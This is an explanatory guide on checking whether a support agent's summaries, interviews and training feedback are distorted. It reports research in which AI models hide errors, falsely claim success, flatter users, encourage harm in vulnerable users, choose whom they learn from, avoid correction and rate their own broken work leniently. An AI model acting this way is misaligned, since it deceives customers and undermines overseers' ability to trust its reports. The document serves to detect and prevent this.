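Summarising many comments at once adds the problem of whose opinions get in. Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, gave models eight reviews of a product and asked for a 50-word summary. For each review $d_i$, they estimated how well the summary $S$ covered it, and subtracted the average for all eight to get a difference $c(d_i, S)$. Their measure of imbalance in one summary is

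$$EC = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\,\mathbb{E}[\,c(d_i, S) \mid a_i = k\,]\,\right|$$

where $a_i$ is the review's sentiment and $K$ is 3, for positive, neutral and negative. A score of zero means that the summary covers all three groups equally well. A second measure pools the differences from all the summaries before taking the absolute value, so a summary that favours praise can offset one that favours complaints.

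Three small models scored between 8.0 and 8.4 on the first measure and between 1.9 and 2.8 on the second. Individual summaries were therefore often unbalanced, but much of the imbalance cancelled out over many summaries. A head of support who reads one page a month sees too few summaries to benefit much from this.

Li and colleagues reduced the imbalance by training each model to prefer the most even of several candidate summaries. The first measure fell to between 6.2 and 6.9 and the second to below 0.5, with no loss of quality. Prompting the models to be fair also reduced the imbalance, but it made the summaries worse, especially for Gemma 2.

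In *REFER* (2025), Huang, Fayek and Zhang tested a different instruction, asking models to count the positive and negative reviews before writing. On one measure of imbalance, where lower is better, this improved GPT-4o-mini's score from 30.8 to 27.3 but worsened Llama 3 8B's from 28.0 to 33.9. The method worked best with larger models and an added instruction to reason step by step.

Other methods select comments before the model summarizes them. Marozzo and Iannicelli (2026), in *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization*, warn that models tend to give majority views too much weight. They classify opinions by sentiment, emotion and topic, then select a small set with the same proportions as the whole. But their simplest method ranks comments by how many words from the main topics they contain. A comment about a stranger's address shares few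 words with hundreds of comments about late refunds, so it could easily be left out.

Even a summary that gave each complaint space in proportion to its frequency would leave that complaint out. Six comments out of 3,000 are 0.2%, which is less than one word on a 400-word page. The shop should list the kinds of complaint that must appear however rare they are, such as privacy breaches and double charges.

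### Clio's checks and limits

Anthropic uses Claude to study conversations with Claude on a much larger scale. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this while protecting users' privacy. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the system extracts general patterns and omits private or sensitive details.

In the study by Sharma and colleagues, a small Claude model screened 1.5 million conversations and discarded those with no apparent relevance to the risks under study. A larger Claude model rated each remaining conversation on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe" and described the behaviour in it. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group, adding quotes that were "illustrative but not verbatim".

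This can find things that a person reading at random would miss. The most common severe risk, that a conversation might seriously distort the user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,100 of them. Someone who read 200 random conversations would have a 14% chance of seeing at least one.

Over 95% of the ratings were within one level of the human labels. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe". The screening step kept almost 90% of the conversations rated moderate or severe on any of the measures, and the rest never reached the later steps.

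Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that during development, cluster summaries "were not always perfectly faithful to their underlying transcripts". Ratings and summaries sometimes contradicted each other. In one case this helped the researchers, who were looking for users who treated Claude as an authority. The summaries showed that some of the flagged users had instead made Claude call them "Master". The researchers say the method gives a broad understanding, and warn against treating its figures as precise.

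Because the quotes aren't verbatim, a reader can't trace them to what somebody wrote. Anthropic accepts this to protect privacy. A shop that is allowed to read its own customers' comments can ask the agent to cite comment numbers for every sentence in the summary. A person can then check whether those comments support the sentence, but can't tell from the numbers what the agent left out.

### When a model asks the questions

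An agent can also interview customers, which lets it influence their comments before it summarises them. Anthropic (2025) describes a tool called Anthropic Interviewer that interviewed 1,250 professionals about AI for 10 to 15 minutes each. Claude drafted the questions from instructions that contained the researchers' goals and hypotheses, and researchers edited the interview plan. Claude then conducted the interviews, chose follow-up questions, and helped analyse the transcripts.

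Telling an AI interviewer the hypotheses helps it ask relevant questions, but may also lead it to pursue answers that fit them. Anthropic lists other limits: participants knew that an AI was asking them about AI, the text-only format hid tone of voice, and researchers with different interests might have drawn different conclusions.

People's accounts of their habits differed from usage data. In the interviews, 65% said AI mainly helped them with tasks and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. In Claude conversations, the shares were 47% and 49%. The two groups of users weren't the same, so inaccurate self-reports are only one possible reason for the difference.

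Nearly 98% of participants rated their satisfaction with the interview at 5 or higher out of 7, and 97% did the same for how well it captured their thoughts. However, these ratings cover only the conversation, not the analysis that followed. Anthropic also published the transcripts with participants' consent, which is a better safeguard because outsiders can repeat the analysis.

For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, the same tool interviewed 80,508 Claude users. It asked everyone a set list of questions and adapted the follow-ups. One set question was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" The tool then asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision, and 81% said yes. That question is easy to say yes to, because one useful experience is enough.

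Follow-up questions changed what people appeared to want. Many began by talking about productivity but mentioned other priorities when Claude asked what they hoped greater productivity would make possible. For example, a wish to automate email became a wish for more time with family. The second answer may well be the deeper one, but Claude assigned each person a single main hope, so whether someone counted under "professional excellence" or "time freedom" could depend on the follow-up.

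The interview also asked about hopes before concerns, and Anthropic acknowledges that this may have led people to dwell on the positive. It argues that the order can't explain everything, because the link between a hope and the matching fear was much stronger for some topics than for others. That is a fair defence of the link, but it doesn't show that the overall balance of hopes and fears would be the same if the interview had asked about concerns first.

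An open question measures how many people raise a topic, which may be far fewer than would agree if asked about it directly. In the interviews, 22.3% of people raised concerns about jobs and the economy. In a separate survey by Anthropic, 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, as were 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. The samples also differ, so the gap can't be entirely due to the wording of the questions.

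Asking follow-up questions selectively has much the same effect as choosing which customers to survey. Suppose 1,000 customers each have one good and one bad thing to say about their refund, and they mention each point 30% of the time without prompting and 80% of the time when asked about it. If the agent asks everyone about the good thing but only a quarter of them about the bad one, it collects 800 good remarks and 425 bad ones. Even a faithful summary would contain almost twice as much praise as criticism.

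To measure the effect of question order, software outside the agent can ask a random half of the customers about problems first and the other half about what went well first. It should also log every follow-up and send some of them at random. If problems come up in 60% of the interviews that start with them and 40% of the others, the order matters a great deal. With 500 customers in each group, the margin of error on that 20-point difference would be about six points.

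### Models that judge their own actions

An agent may also judge its own work too leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models are more lenient when they rate their own actions. They evaluated ten models on tasks that included writing software fixes and handling email. Automated tests established which fixes worked, and a model rated how likely each fix was to be correct.

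The researchers varied where the fix appeared. In the baseline, they put it in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other two arrangements, the model wrote the fix and then rated it, either in the same response or in a later one in the same conversation. They used the same kind of score as Advani, here the chance that a random working fix got a higher rating than a random broken one.

| Where the model saw its fix | Score |
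|---|---|
| In a user's message in a new conversation | 0.99 |
| In the response it was still writing | 0.89 |
| In its own earlier response | 0.92 |

The fall from 0.99 to 0.89 means that the model ranked a broken fix above a working one about 11% of the time instead of 1%, mainly because it gave broken fixes higher ratings. The score stayed at 0.99 when a different model rated the fixes in the same arrangements. A developer who tested a monitor only on other models' work could therefore overestimate how well the monitor would judge its own.

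Telling a model that it had written the code usually made a difference of less than half a point on a ten-point scale. The bias appeared when the code's place in the conversation implied that the model had written it. Letting a model reason more didn't consistently reduce the bias.

This evidence bears only indirectly on the monthly summary, because Khullar and colleagues tested how models rate actions, not how they summarise what other people have written about those actions. If the shop's agent reads the 3,000 comments in a new conversation, its situation is closest to the baseline, even if it knows that the comments are about its own work. The bias is a more serious concern if the agent summarises each complaint at the end of the conversation in which it handled the refund. The shop can easily avoid this by starting a new conversation for every summary, though that wouldn't remove a habit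 of writing favourable summaries that the agent had learned in training.

### Planting known complaints

The shop can measure what its agent leaves out by adding invented complaints to copies of the comments. Someone independent of the vendor writes 40 realistic complaints, each about a specific problem the shop would want to know about even if only one customer had it. A one-page summary has no room for 40 problems, so the shop makes ten copies of the month's comments and inserts a different four complaints at random places in each. The agent summarises every copy under its usual instructions, without being told about the test.

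A person then looks for each complaint in the summaries, using a rule the shop set in advance. For example, "a customer received someone else's address" would count, but "some customers raised concerns" wouldn't. The person's list should also include complaints that nobody planted. If the person marks several of those as found, the rule is too loose.

Suppose the person finds 28 of the 40 planted complaints. The agent's recall is then 70%. The Wilson method, which Sharma and colleagues also used, gives a 95% interval for a proportion $\hat{p}$ from $n$ cases:

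$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat{p}$ = 0.7, $n$ = 40 and $z$ = 1.96, the interval runs from about 55% to 82%, so the agent could be missing between 18% and 45% of such complaints. The formula treats the 40 results as independent, but including one complaint leaves less room for others from the same copy, so the real uncertainty may be somewhat larger.

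The same test can show whether the agent protects itself. The shop makes 20 of the complaints about the agent and 20 about the delivery company, matched for seriousness and length. Suppose the summaries include 17 of the complaints about the delivery company but only 11 of those about the agent. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in 12, so the shop should repeat the test with, say, 80 complaints of each kind before drawing a conclusion.

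If recall is low, the shop can change the instructions or allow a longer summary, then run the test again with new complaints. It should keep the test copies apart from its real records so the invented complaints don't end up in its statistics.

### Counts and second readers

Vague words do less harm when fixed numbers appear beside them. The shop's software can print the number of conversations, comments and missing payments next to the agent's prose, along with how many comments the agent received. If the agent writes "Some customers mentioned delays", a reader who also sees "600 of 3,000 comments" can tell how common those complaints were. If a model sorts the comments into categories, a person should check a sample of its work. The shop should also define the categories before the month begins, so that the agent can't make delays look rarer by moving some of them into "general questions".

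A blind re-reading can check the counts. Someone sorts 200 randomly chosen comments before seeing the agent's page, because the page could influence how they interpret the comments. In the example, about 40 of the 200 would describe chasing a refund, which gives an estimate of 20%, plus or minus about 5.5 points. If the agent wrote "a few customers", the reader would know it had understated the problem. But the sample has a 66% chance of containing none of the six comments about a stranger's address, so re-reading can't replace the planted complaints.

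The shop can also have a second model summarise the comments, and ask a person to investigate any problem that appears in only one of the summaries. The second model should come from a different family, with a different developer and design. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier research in which models preferred text written by closely related models. Related models may also overlook the same problems.

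The shop can use the planted complaints to test whether the second model helps. Suppose the agent misses 12 of the 40 and the second model misses 10. If their mistakes were unrelated, about three complaints would be missed by both. If both miss nine, the second summary adds little, and the shop would do better to pay a person to read more of the comments.

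## Finding out whether training rewards the agent for shaping its feedback

The checks so far are for an agent that doesn't change, so the shop can measure a bias in the ratings and allow for it. If the developer trains the next version on those ratings, the bias also changes the agent.

The shop's agent now promises a refund after all 2,000 failed payments. Suppose an early version did so only 10% of the time, and otherwise explained that the payment system had rejected the refund. Customers give good ratings to 90% of the promises and 30% of the explanations, and the developer trains each new version to imitate the well-rated conversations. If $p$ is the share of failed payments after which the agent makes a false promise, the share in the next version is

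$$p_{\text{next}} = \frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.3\,(1-p)}$$

The share rises from 10% to 25%, then 50%, 75% and 90%. Over the same four rounds, good ratings in these conversations rise from 36% to 84%, though the number of refunds that arrive does not increase. This is feedback gaming, which is behaviour learned in training that raises ratings without serving the user better. It can happen without any plan by the model or any information about the ratings, because training makes the model copy the replies people liked.

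*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at Meta, where chatbot users could put a heart on a message. They did so for about 0.1% of messages, often as a friendly way to end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The researchers built a reward model, which predicts hearts, and combined its score with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three chatbots that differed only in the weight given to the hearts score, each answering at least a million prompts from real users.

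| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Both chatbots trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one published example, a chatbot answered a user's greeting with "It was nice chatting with you." Users tended to click a heart when leaving, so training on hearts taught the chatbots to end conversations.

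### When the agent picks whom it learns from

In both examples the goal stays fixed and the agent's behaviour moves towards it. Ratings can also determine what the goal will be, for instance when a developer surveys customers to learn what they value and rewards the next version for providing it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. The paper represents the goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible course of events.

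In their example, a child can't decide between banking and medicine and asks one parent, whose answer determines the child's goal. Success comes more easily in banking, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the goal is to become a banker and 1 if it is to become a doctor. Whether the choice of parent matters depends on what each parent would answer.

| What the parents would answer | What the choice of parent does | Kind of learning |
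|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with banking and medicine equally likely | Nothing, since either parent reveals the same fact | Uninfluenceable |
| Banking or medicine, each parent independently with even chances | Changes the goal in some worlds, but not on average | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother certainly banking, the father certainly medicine | Decides the goal | Riggable |

In symbols, let $h$ be the full history of what the agent did and observed, $\pi$ its policy (its rule for choosing actions), and $P(R \mid h)$ the probability that it ends up with reward function $R$. Learning is unriggable if the expected reward function,

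$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R,$$

is the same for every policy, including from any point partway through. It is uninfluenceable if the history matters only as evidence about which world $\mu$ the agent is in:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable, but the example of the two independent parents shows that unriggable learning can still be influenceable. When the mother favours banking and the father favours medicine, asking her would make banking the right goal and asking him would make it medicine, so the right goal depends on which parent the agent asks and isn't a fixed fact about the world.

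A riggable process can lead an agent to act against every goal it might have. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career turns out to be right. The child still asks her, because it can then earn 10 − 1 = 9 points, compared with 1 point after asking the father. Yet asking the father would have scored one point more by both the banker's standard and the doctor's.

The agent may also avoid asking. In a simulation by Armstrong and colleagues, both parents would say "doctor" if asked, but an agent that asks neither gives the doctor and banker goals half weight each. Going straight for the banker's money then scores half of 10, minus 0.1 for the step, or 4.9. Asking would leave at most 1 point to earn, so the agent doesn't ask. Under the doctor goal, which both parents would have given it, the agent scores −0.1.

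An agent can manipulate even an unriggable process. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that plays White or Black depending on a coin flip and is rewarded if its side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards, so that playing White earns a reward for a Black win and playing Black earns one for a White win. Each reward still has a 50% chance, so the average is unchanged, but the program now gets its reward by losing, which is much easier.

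Suppose the shop's customers whose refunds arrived prefer short, cheerful messages, while those whose payments failed would have preferred a clear warning. If the agent chooses who answers the survey, it also chooses which kind of message the next version is rewarded for. Armstrong and colleagues propose using the goal the learning process would have learned if the agent had followed some fixed default policy. The shop comes close to this for the choice of respondents if software invites customers at random. But the researchers warn that any learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and most developers want to keep that ability.

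### Tracing the paths from a message to the reward

Developers can use a causal influence diagram before training to look for ways the agent could gain reward by shaping its feedback. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) draws the agent's decisions as squares, its reward as a diamond and everything else as circles. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows information the agent has when it decides.

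The support agent's diagram has two squares, the message it writes and its choice of whom to invite. The circles are the state of the refund, the customer's belief about the refund, the customers who answer, and the rating. A dotted arrow runs from the payment system's error to the message, because the agent can see the error. No arrow runs from the error to the customer's belief, because the customer can't. Three routes lead to the diamond:

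| Route to the reward | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Message → refund → belief → rating → reward | Gets the refund paid, which pleases the customer |
| Message → belief → rating → reward | Persuades the customer that the refund is coming |
| Invitation → who answers → rating → reward | Asks customers who are already pleased |

An agent can gain by influencing something only if a path that follows the arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to the reward. The path can include dotted arrows, because what the agent learns can change its later decisions. The shop wants only the first route. Asking for ratings after the outcome is known weakens the direct arrow from message to belief, and having software send the invitations removes the third route. Taking the reward from the ledger would bypass belief, but then someone has to make sure that no arrow runs from the agent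 to the ledger.

The method can rule out an incentive if the diagram is right, but it can't show that one exists, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. For example, customers might ignore what the agent tells them, and then the second route wouldn't increase the agent's reward.

An agent can also affect the standard by which it will be judged if this month's ratings train the reward model that scores next month's agent. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which the designers want an agent to collect diamonds but have mistakenly rewarded it for rocks. The agent can meet a user who corrects the reward, or step on tiles that change it. An agent that maximises the reward it receives changes the reward so that rocks and diamonds both score positively, and collects both. A second agent evaluates the future by its current reward and predicts that a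 correction would change its later actions, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

These models assume an agent that learns while it acts, but a support model usually stays the same between releases. Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to carry over to models trained this way, but leave the details to others. Training reinforces only behaviour the model happens to try, so a route in the diagram may go unused for a long time.

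### When the person giving feedback sees only a log

The route through belief is most open when the person can't check what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse training in which a person compares runs of an agent but sees only its logs. Let $G$ be the true value of a run and $G_{\text{obs}}$ its value as the person estimates it, averaging over everything that could have produced that log. Training on the person's choices favours the agent with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$. For each run, the overestimate and the underestimate are

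$$E^+ = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\, G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained agent with the agent that actually performs best. In deceptive inflation, the trained agent looks better than the best agent, and evaluators overestimate it by more on average. In overjustification, evaluators underestimate the trained agent by less on average, but it performs worse because it has spent effort on making a good impression. They prove that training produces at least one of these failures if events fully determine the log and the agents that look best are not the ones that are best.

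In the main example, an agent installs a graphics driver, which earns 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages, but hiding a failure subtracts another point because the person dislikes not being told. A log that mentions only the driver could therefore mean that the agent hid a failure or that it never tried to install CUDA. Suppose the person thinks these two explanations are equally likely, and the CUDA installation works half the time.

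| | Agent shows errors | Agent hides errors |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the installation works | 11 | 11 |
| True value if it fails | −4 | −5 |
| Apparent value if it fails | −4 | −2 |
| Average true value | 3.5 | 3 |
| Average apparent value | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The −2 is the average of 1, for an agent that stopped after the driver, and −5, for one that hid a failure. Training selects the agent that hides errors, and the person overestimates it by 1.5 points on average. In general, if hiding a failure subtracts $r$ points, training favours hiding as long as the person's suspicion is below $5/(5+r)$, which is 83% when $r$ = 1. In the researchers' simulations, the trained agent's behaviour switched at the predicted level.

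More suspicion doesn't always help. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten and the person is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure. The best agent would stop after the driver and earn 1 point, but this person would estimate its score at −4.4. If the agent tries the installation and leaves errors visible, its average score and the person's average estimate are both −2.5. Training therefore selects an agent that attempts a nearly hopeless installation to prove that it hid nothing, which is called overjustification.

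The shop's customers are closer to the first case. Seven in nine of the agent's promises come true, so they have little reason to be suspicious. They are also worse off than the person in the model, because the support agent can write that the money is on its way, whereas the model's agent can hide an error but can't describe the outcome in its own words.

Lang and colleagues also tried giving the training algorithm information about what the person believes when they see each log. This produced the best agent in three of four test cases, one of them by luck. It failed in the example above because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not error messages were switched off. The algorithm therefore can't infer from the person's choices how much they value each kind of success, and it may wrongly learn to favour success with the messages switched off.

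### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues, whose booking agent learned to report failed bookings as successful, tested whether language models discover such behaviour on their own. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Other models played the users and gave a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained Llama on those ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

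| Task | What simulated users liked | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not hearing about an error | To claim success, ignore the error or discourage the booking |
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Advising on a risky step, such as trying smoking | A good experience after taking it | To leave out the drawbacks |
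| Answering political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, although most had been almost absent at the start. Similar increases occurred in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for people seeking help with a personal problem. The researchers therefore repeated that task with two kinds of user: those described as gullible or overdependent, who approved of harmful encouragement, and those described as independent, who did not. When only 2% of users were gullible or overdependent, the chatbot still learned to encourage them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The same happened when the descriptions didn't call these users gullible.

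Training can produce this because the model doesn't have to please one group at the expense of the other. If anything in a conversation distinguishes the two kinds of user, a reply that pleases 2% of users can become more likely with them alone. The gain barely changes the average. If good ratings rose from 40% to 90% among 200 of the shop's 10,000 customers, the shop's overall score would rise by one percentage point.

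The attempted remedies did less than the researchers expected. Mixing in standard safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, had little effect on the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's results on publicly available safety tests. An overseer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked. Even without the safety examples, training on ratings often left scores for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) unchanged. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's.

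The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from avoiding bad ratings by claiming success, but the chatbot learned a subtler way to avoid them. It talked customers out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

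Reading the model's written reasoning wouldn't have answered the question either, because it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said.

### The April 2025 ChatGPT update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

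In an early assessment, OpenAI writes that several changes in the update, rather than thumbs-up data alone, may have combined to cause the sycophancy. The changes included better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, as well as an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial, but together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, "likely amplifying the shift", and that memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases.

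The thumbs data therefore probably contributed to the sycophancy, but nobody outside the company can judge how much, because OpenAI did not publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without them. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), described the problem more broadly as too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

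Before the release, some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy, and it released the update because its other tests looked good and a small trial suggested that users liked the model. But its user trials measure, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training. If training teaches a model to please the users who give ratings, the model will tend to do well in a trial that counts those ratings. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

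### Do the experiments exaggerate the risk?

A sceptic could object that Williams and colleagues built the problem into their experiments. They wrote the instructions that made simulated users approve of bad replies, and they concede that rewarding the chatbot when a user enjoys a harmful step is unrealistic. They also trained on ratings alone, while developers usually combine ratings with other rewards or use them more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model for social chat. The team tried several kinds of user reaction but kept only two, thumbs up and whether the user carried on talking, and used them only to select training examples. They still call using such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

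Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of users is enough, and that repeated deployment to real people would be costly and perhaps unethical. They also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained on human judgements learned to mislead the people judging them. The reply is stronger for the booking task than for personal problems. The results on personal problems depend on how an invented minority behaves, while the booking result requires only that customers can't see a failed tool call, which is true of all the shop's customers.

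Real users might catch tricks that simulated users miss, at least when the failure is visible. Jackson and colleagues argue along these lines for Composer, the coding model that learned to make broken tool calls. They say people trying to get work done are less forgiving than a simulation, so each attempt to cheat works like a bug report. This is less plausible when users never find out about the failure. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2026) in which advisers running on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. The odds that people chose a worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. The experiment shows that ratings can fail to reveal a hidden objective, but not that training would create one, because the researchers gave the advisers theirs.

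Another reason for caution is that the papers by Lang and by Williams date from 2024, before any current model. This hardly affects Lang and colleagues' theorem, which applies to any agent that meets its assumptions. It matters more for Williams and colleagues' experiments, which used small models. Newer models have had more safety training, but Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to be more effective at leading models to manipulative behaviour. A shop can't tell from their results which effect is larger for its own agent.

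The experiments are probably a poor guide to how extreme a deployed agent's behaviour would become. Meta's chatbots, trained with real users and mixed rewards, said goodbye too often, which is much milder than encouraging theft. But this habit earned approval without helping anyone, and the chatbots learned it even at the lower weight. A shop should take seriously the possibility that training will push its agent the same way, and measure how strong the effect is.

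### Testing the reward itself

A developer can look for the problem before training a model by collecting 200 conversations in which the payment failed, writing an honest reply and a false promise for each, and having the reward model score both. If the false promise scores higher in 140 cases, that is 70%, give or take about six points, and training will push the agent towards false promises. The developer should also include replies that change the subject or talk the customer out of the refund, since the booking agent turned to such tactics when lying no longer earned it reward.

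If the developer trains directly on ratings, it can compare the ratings already given to honest and false replies about failed payments. A similar check on Meta's data would have revealed the link between hearts and goodbyes in advance. Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and any reward built on approval may have the same weakness.

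The more conclusive test is to train several versions of the agent that differ only in how much weight training gives to ratings, then give each version the same failed payments to handle. If false promises become more common as the weight rises, the ratings are responsible. A shop that buys its agent can't run this test, but it can ask the vendor for the results and for a list of the signals its training uses.

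### Signs to watch after release

Most shops will see only the finished agent. They can still watch for changes that better service wouldn't explain.

| Sign | Example | Other explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings rise while repeat contacts or reversals also rise | More good ratings, but more disputed charges and reopened cases | A payment outage that month |
| The training score jumps but live results don't | The vendor reports a record score, while no more refunds arrive | The score covers other kinds of work |
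| Conversations end sooner | More goodbyes, fewer questions to the customer | Faster service |
| More conversations drop out of the score | A growing share tagged "abandoned" | A change in the tagging rules |
| Behaviour differs by type of user | More promises to trusting customers than to wary ones | The customers asked for different things |

The shop can rule out a bad month by running the old and new versions at the same time and assigning customers to them at random. Suppose each version serves 5,000 customers. Good ratings rise from 80% to 88%, but the share of customers who come back about the same order also rises, from 15.5% to 19%. That 3.5-point increase has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The shop should then keep the old version until it has read a sample of the new one's conversations with returning customers.

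Meta had a similar warning with the twelfth version of its social chat model. A reward model trained on user conversations scored the new version's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. In the live trial, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. A second reward model, trained on in-house conversations, had scored the new replies higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues now treat a rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models' rates, as a sign of trouble. Their final measure was engagement, which can also rise when a product serves people badly, so a shop would do better to compare scores with refunds paid.

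Averages are unlikely to reveal an agent that misleads only a few people. If 2% of customers are affected and their rate of repeat contacts doubles from 15% to 30%, the overall rate rises by 0.3 points. The shop can test for this by sending the agent pairs of invented conversations that are identical except for one trait of the customer. In both, the payment fails, but one customer writes "I trust you to sort this out" and the other writes "I'll check my account on Monday." If the agent falsely promises a refund in 60 of 500 conversations with the trusting customer and 20 of 500 with the wary one, the eight-point gap is much larger than chance would be likely to produce.

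The shop should choose traits from its own records, such as age, fluency, previous complaints and whether the customer has ever disputed a charge, because it can't know in advance which cues the agent has learned to use. As with the planted complaints, it should write new conversations for each test and keep them out of the vendor's training data.

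## Separating the agent from the channels that judge it

The tests described so far detect distorted evidence after the agent has had a chance to tamper with it. The shop can also remove that chance by giving each job in the evaluation channel to software or people outside the agent's control. It can start with the rating requests, which are the easiest to reassign.

### Random invitations from a separate service

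The chat platform already lists all 10,000 refund conversations. Each day, the shop itself runs a small program that finds seven-day-old refund requests and invites each customer with a probability of 5%. The program records that probability next to the conversation number, whether or not it sends an invitation. The agent can't read or change the program.

The program should make the draw on the seventh day, not when the conversation starts. If the agent could find out in advance which 500 customers would get a request, it could take more care with them, and their ratings would no longer represent the other 9,500.

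If a quarter of the 500 answer, the shop gets 125 ratings. With 70% of customers satisfied, the margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{125}} \approx 0.08$$

or about eight points either way.

| | Agent chooses whom to invite | Software invites a random 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 6,200 | 500 |
| Answers | 1,550 | 125 |
| Expected score | 90.3% | 70% |
| Margin of error | 1.5 points | 8 points |
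| Range | 88.8% to 91.8% | 62% to 78% |

The true figure is 70%, so the sample with a twelfth as many answers is much more accurate. Even five ratings from randomly chosen customers would typically be off by about 20 points, which is no worse than the error in the agent's 1,550 ratings.

The main drawback is that small changes become hard to detect. Suppose the next version of the agent satisfies only 60% of customers. With 125 ratings for each version, the ten-point difference would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so the shop could easily miss the drop in the first month. Three months of ratings for each version would reduce the margin to about seven points. Inviting 20% of customers would reduce it to about six points in a single month, but would bother 2,000 people instead of 500. The program could also invite customers with missing payments more often and weight their answers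 using the known invitation probabilities.

Random invitations don't control who answers. At the uneven response rates used earlier, 25% for satisfied customers and 10% for dissatisfied ones, the 500 invitations bring in about 88 good ratings and 15 bad ones, for a score of 85%. The shop can correct much of this by phoning 100 of the 397 people who didn't answer, again chosen at random. In the example, about 66 of them would be satisfied. Combining the two groups in proportion to their size gives

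$$\frac{103 \times 0.854 + 397 \times 0.66}{500} \approx 0.70$$

with a margin of seven or eight points. At ten minutes a call, this takes about 17 hours a month. Some people won't pick up the phone, so part of the bias will remain.

### Logs that reveal later changes

Customers can't report what they didn't see the agent do, so the shop also needs a log that the agent can't rewrite. An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. In an ordinary database, this restriction is only a permission setting that an administrator can switch off. A hash chain lets other people detect a change even if an administrator made it.

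A hash function turns a piece of data into a short fingerprint. In a hash chain, the software calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

where $e_i$ is entry number $i$ and $H$ is the hash function. For a toy version that a reader can check by hand, multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the order number and the dollars paid, and keep the last three digits.

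| Entry | Order | Paid | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5512 | $40 | 7 × 0 + 5512 + 40 = 5552 | 552 |
| 2 | 5513 | $0 | 7 × 552 + 5513 + 0 = 9377 | 377 |
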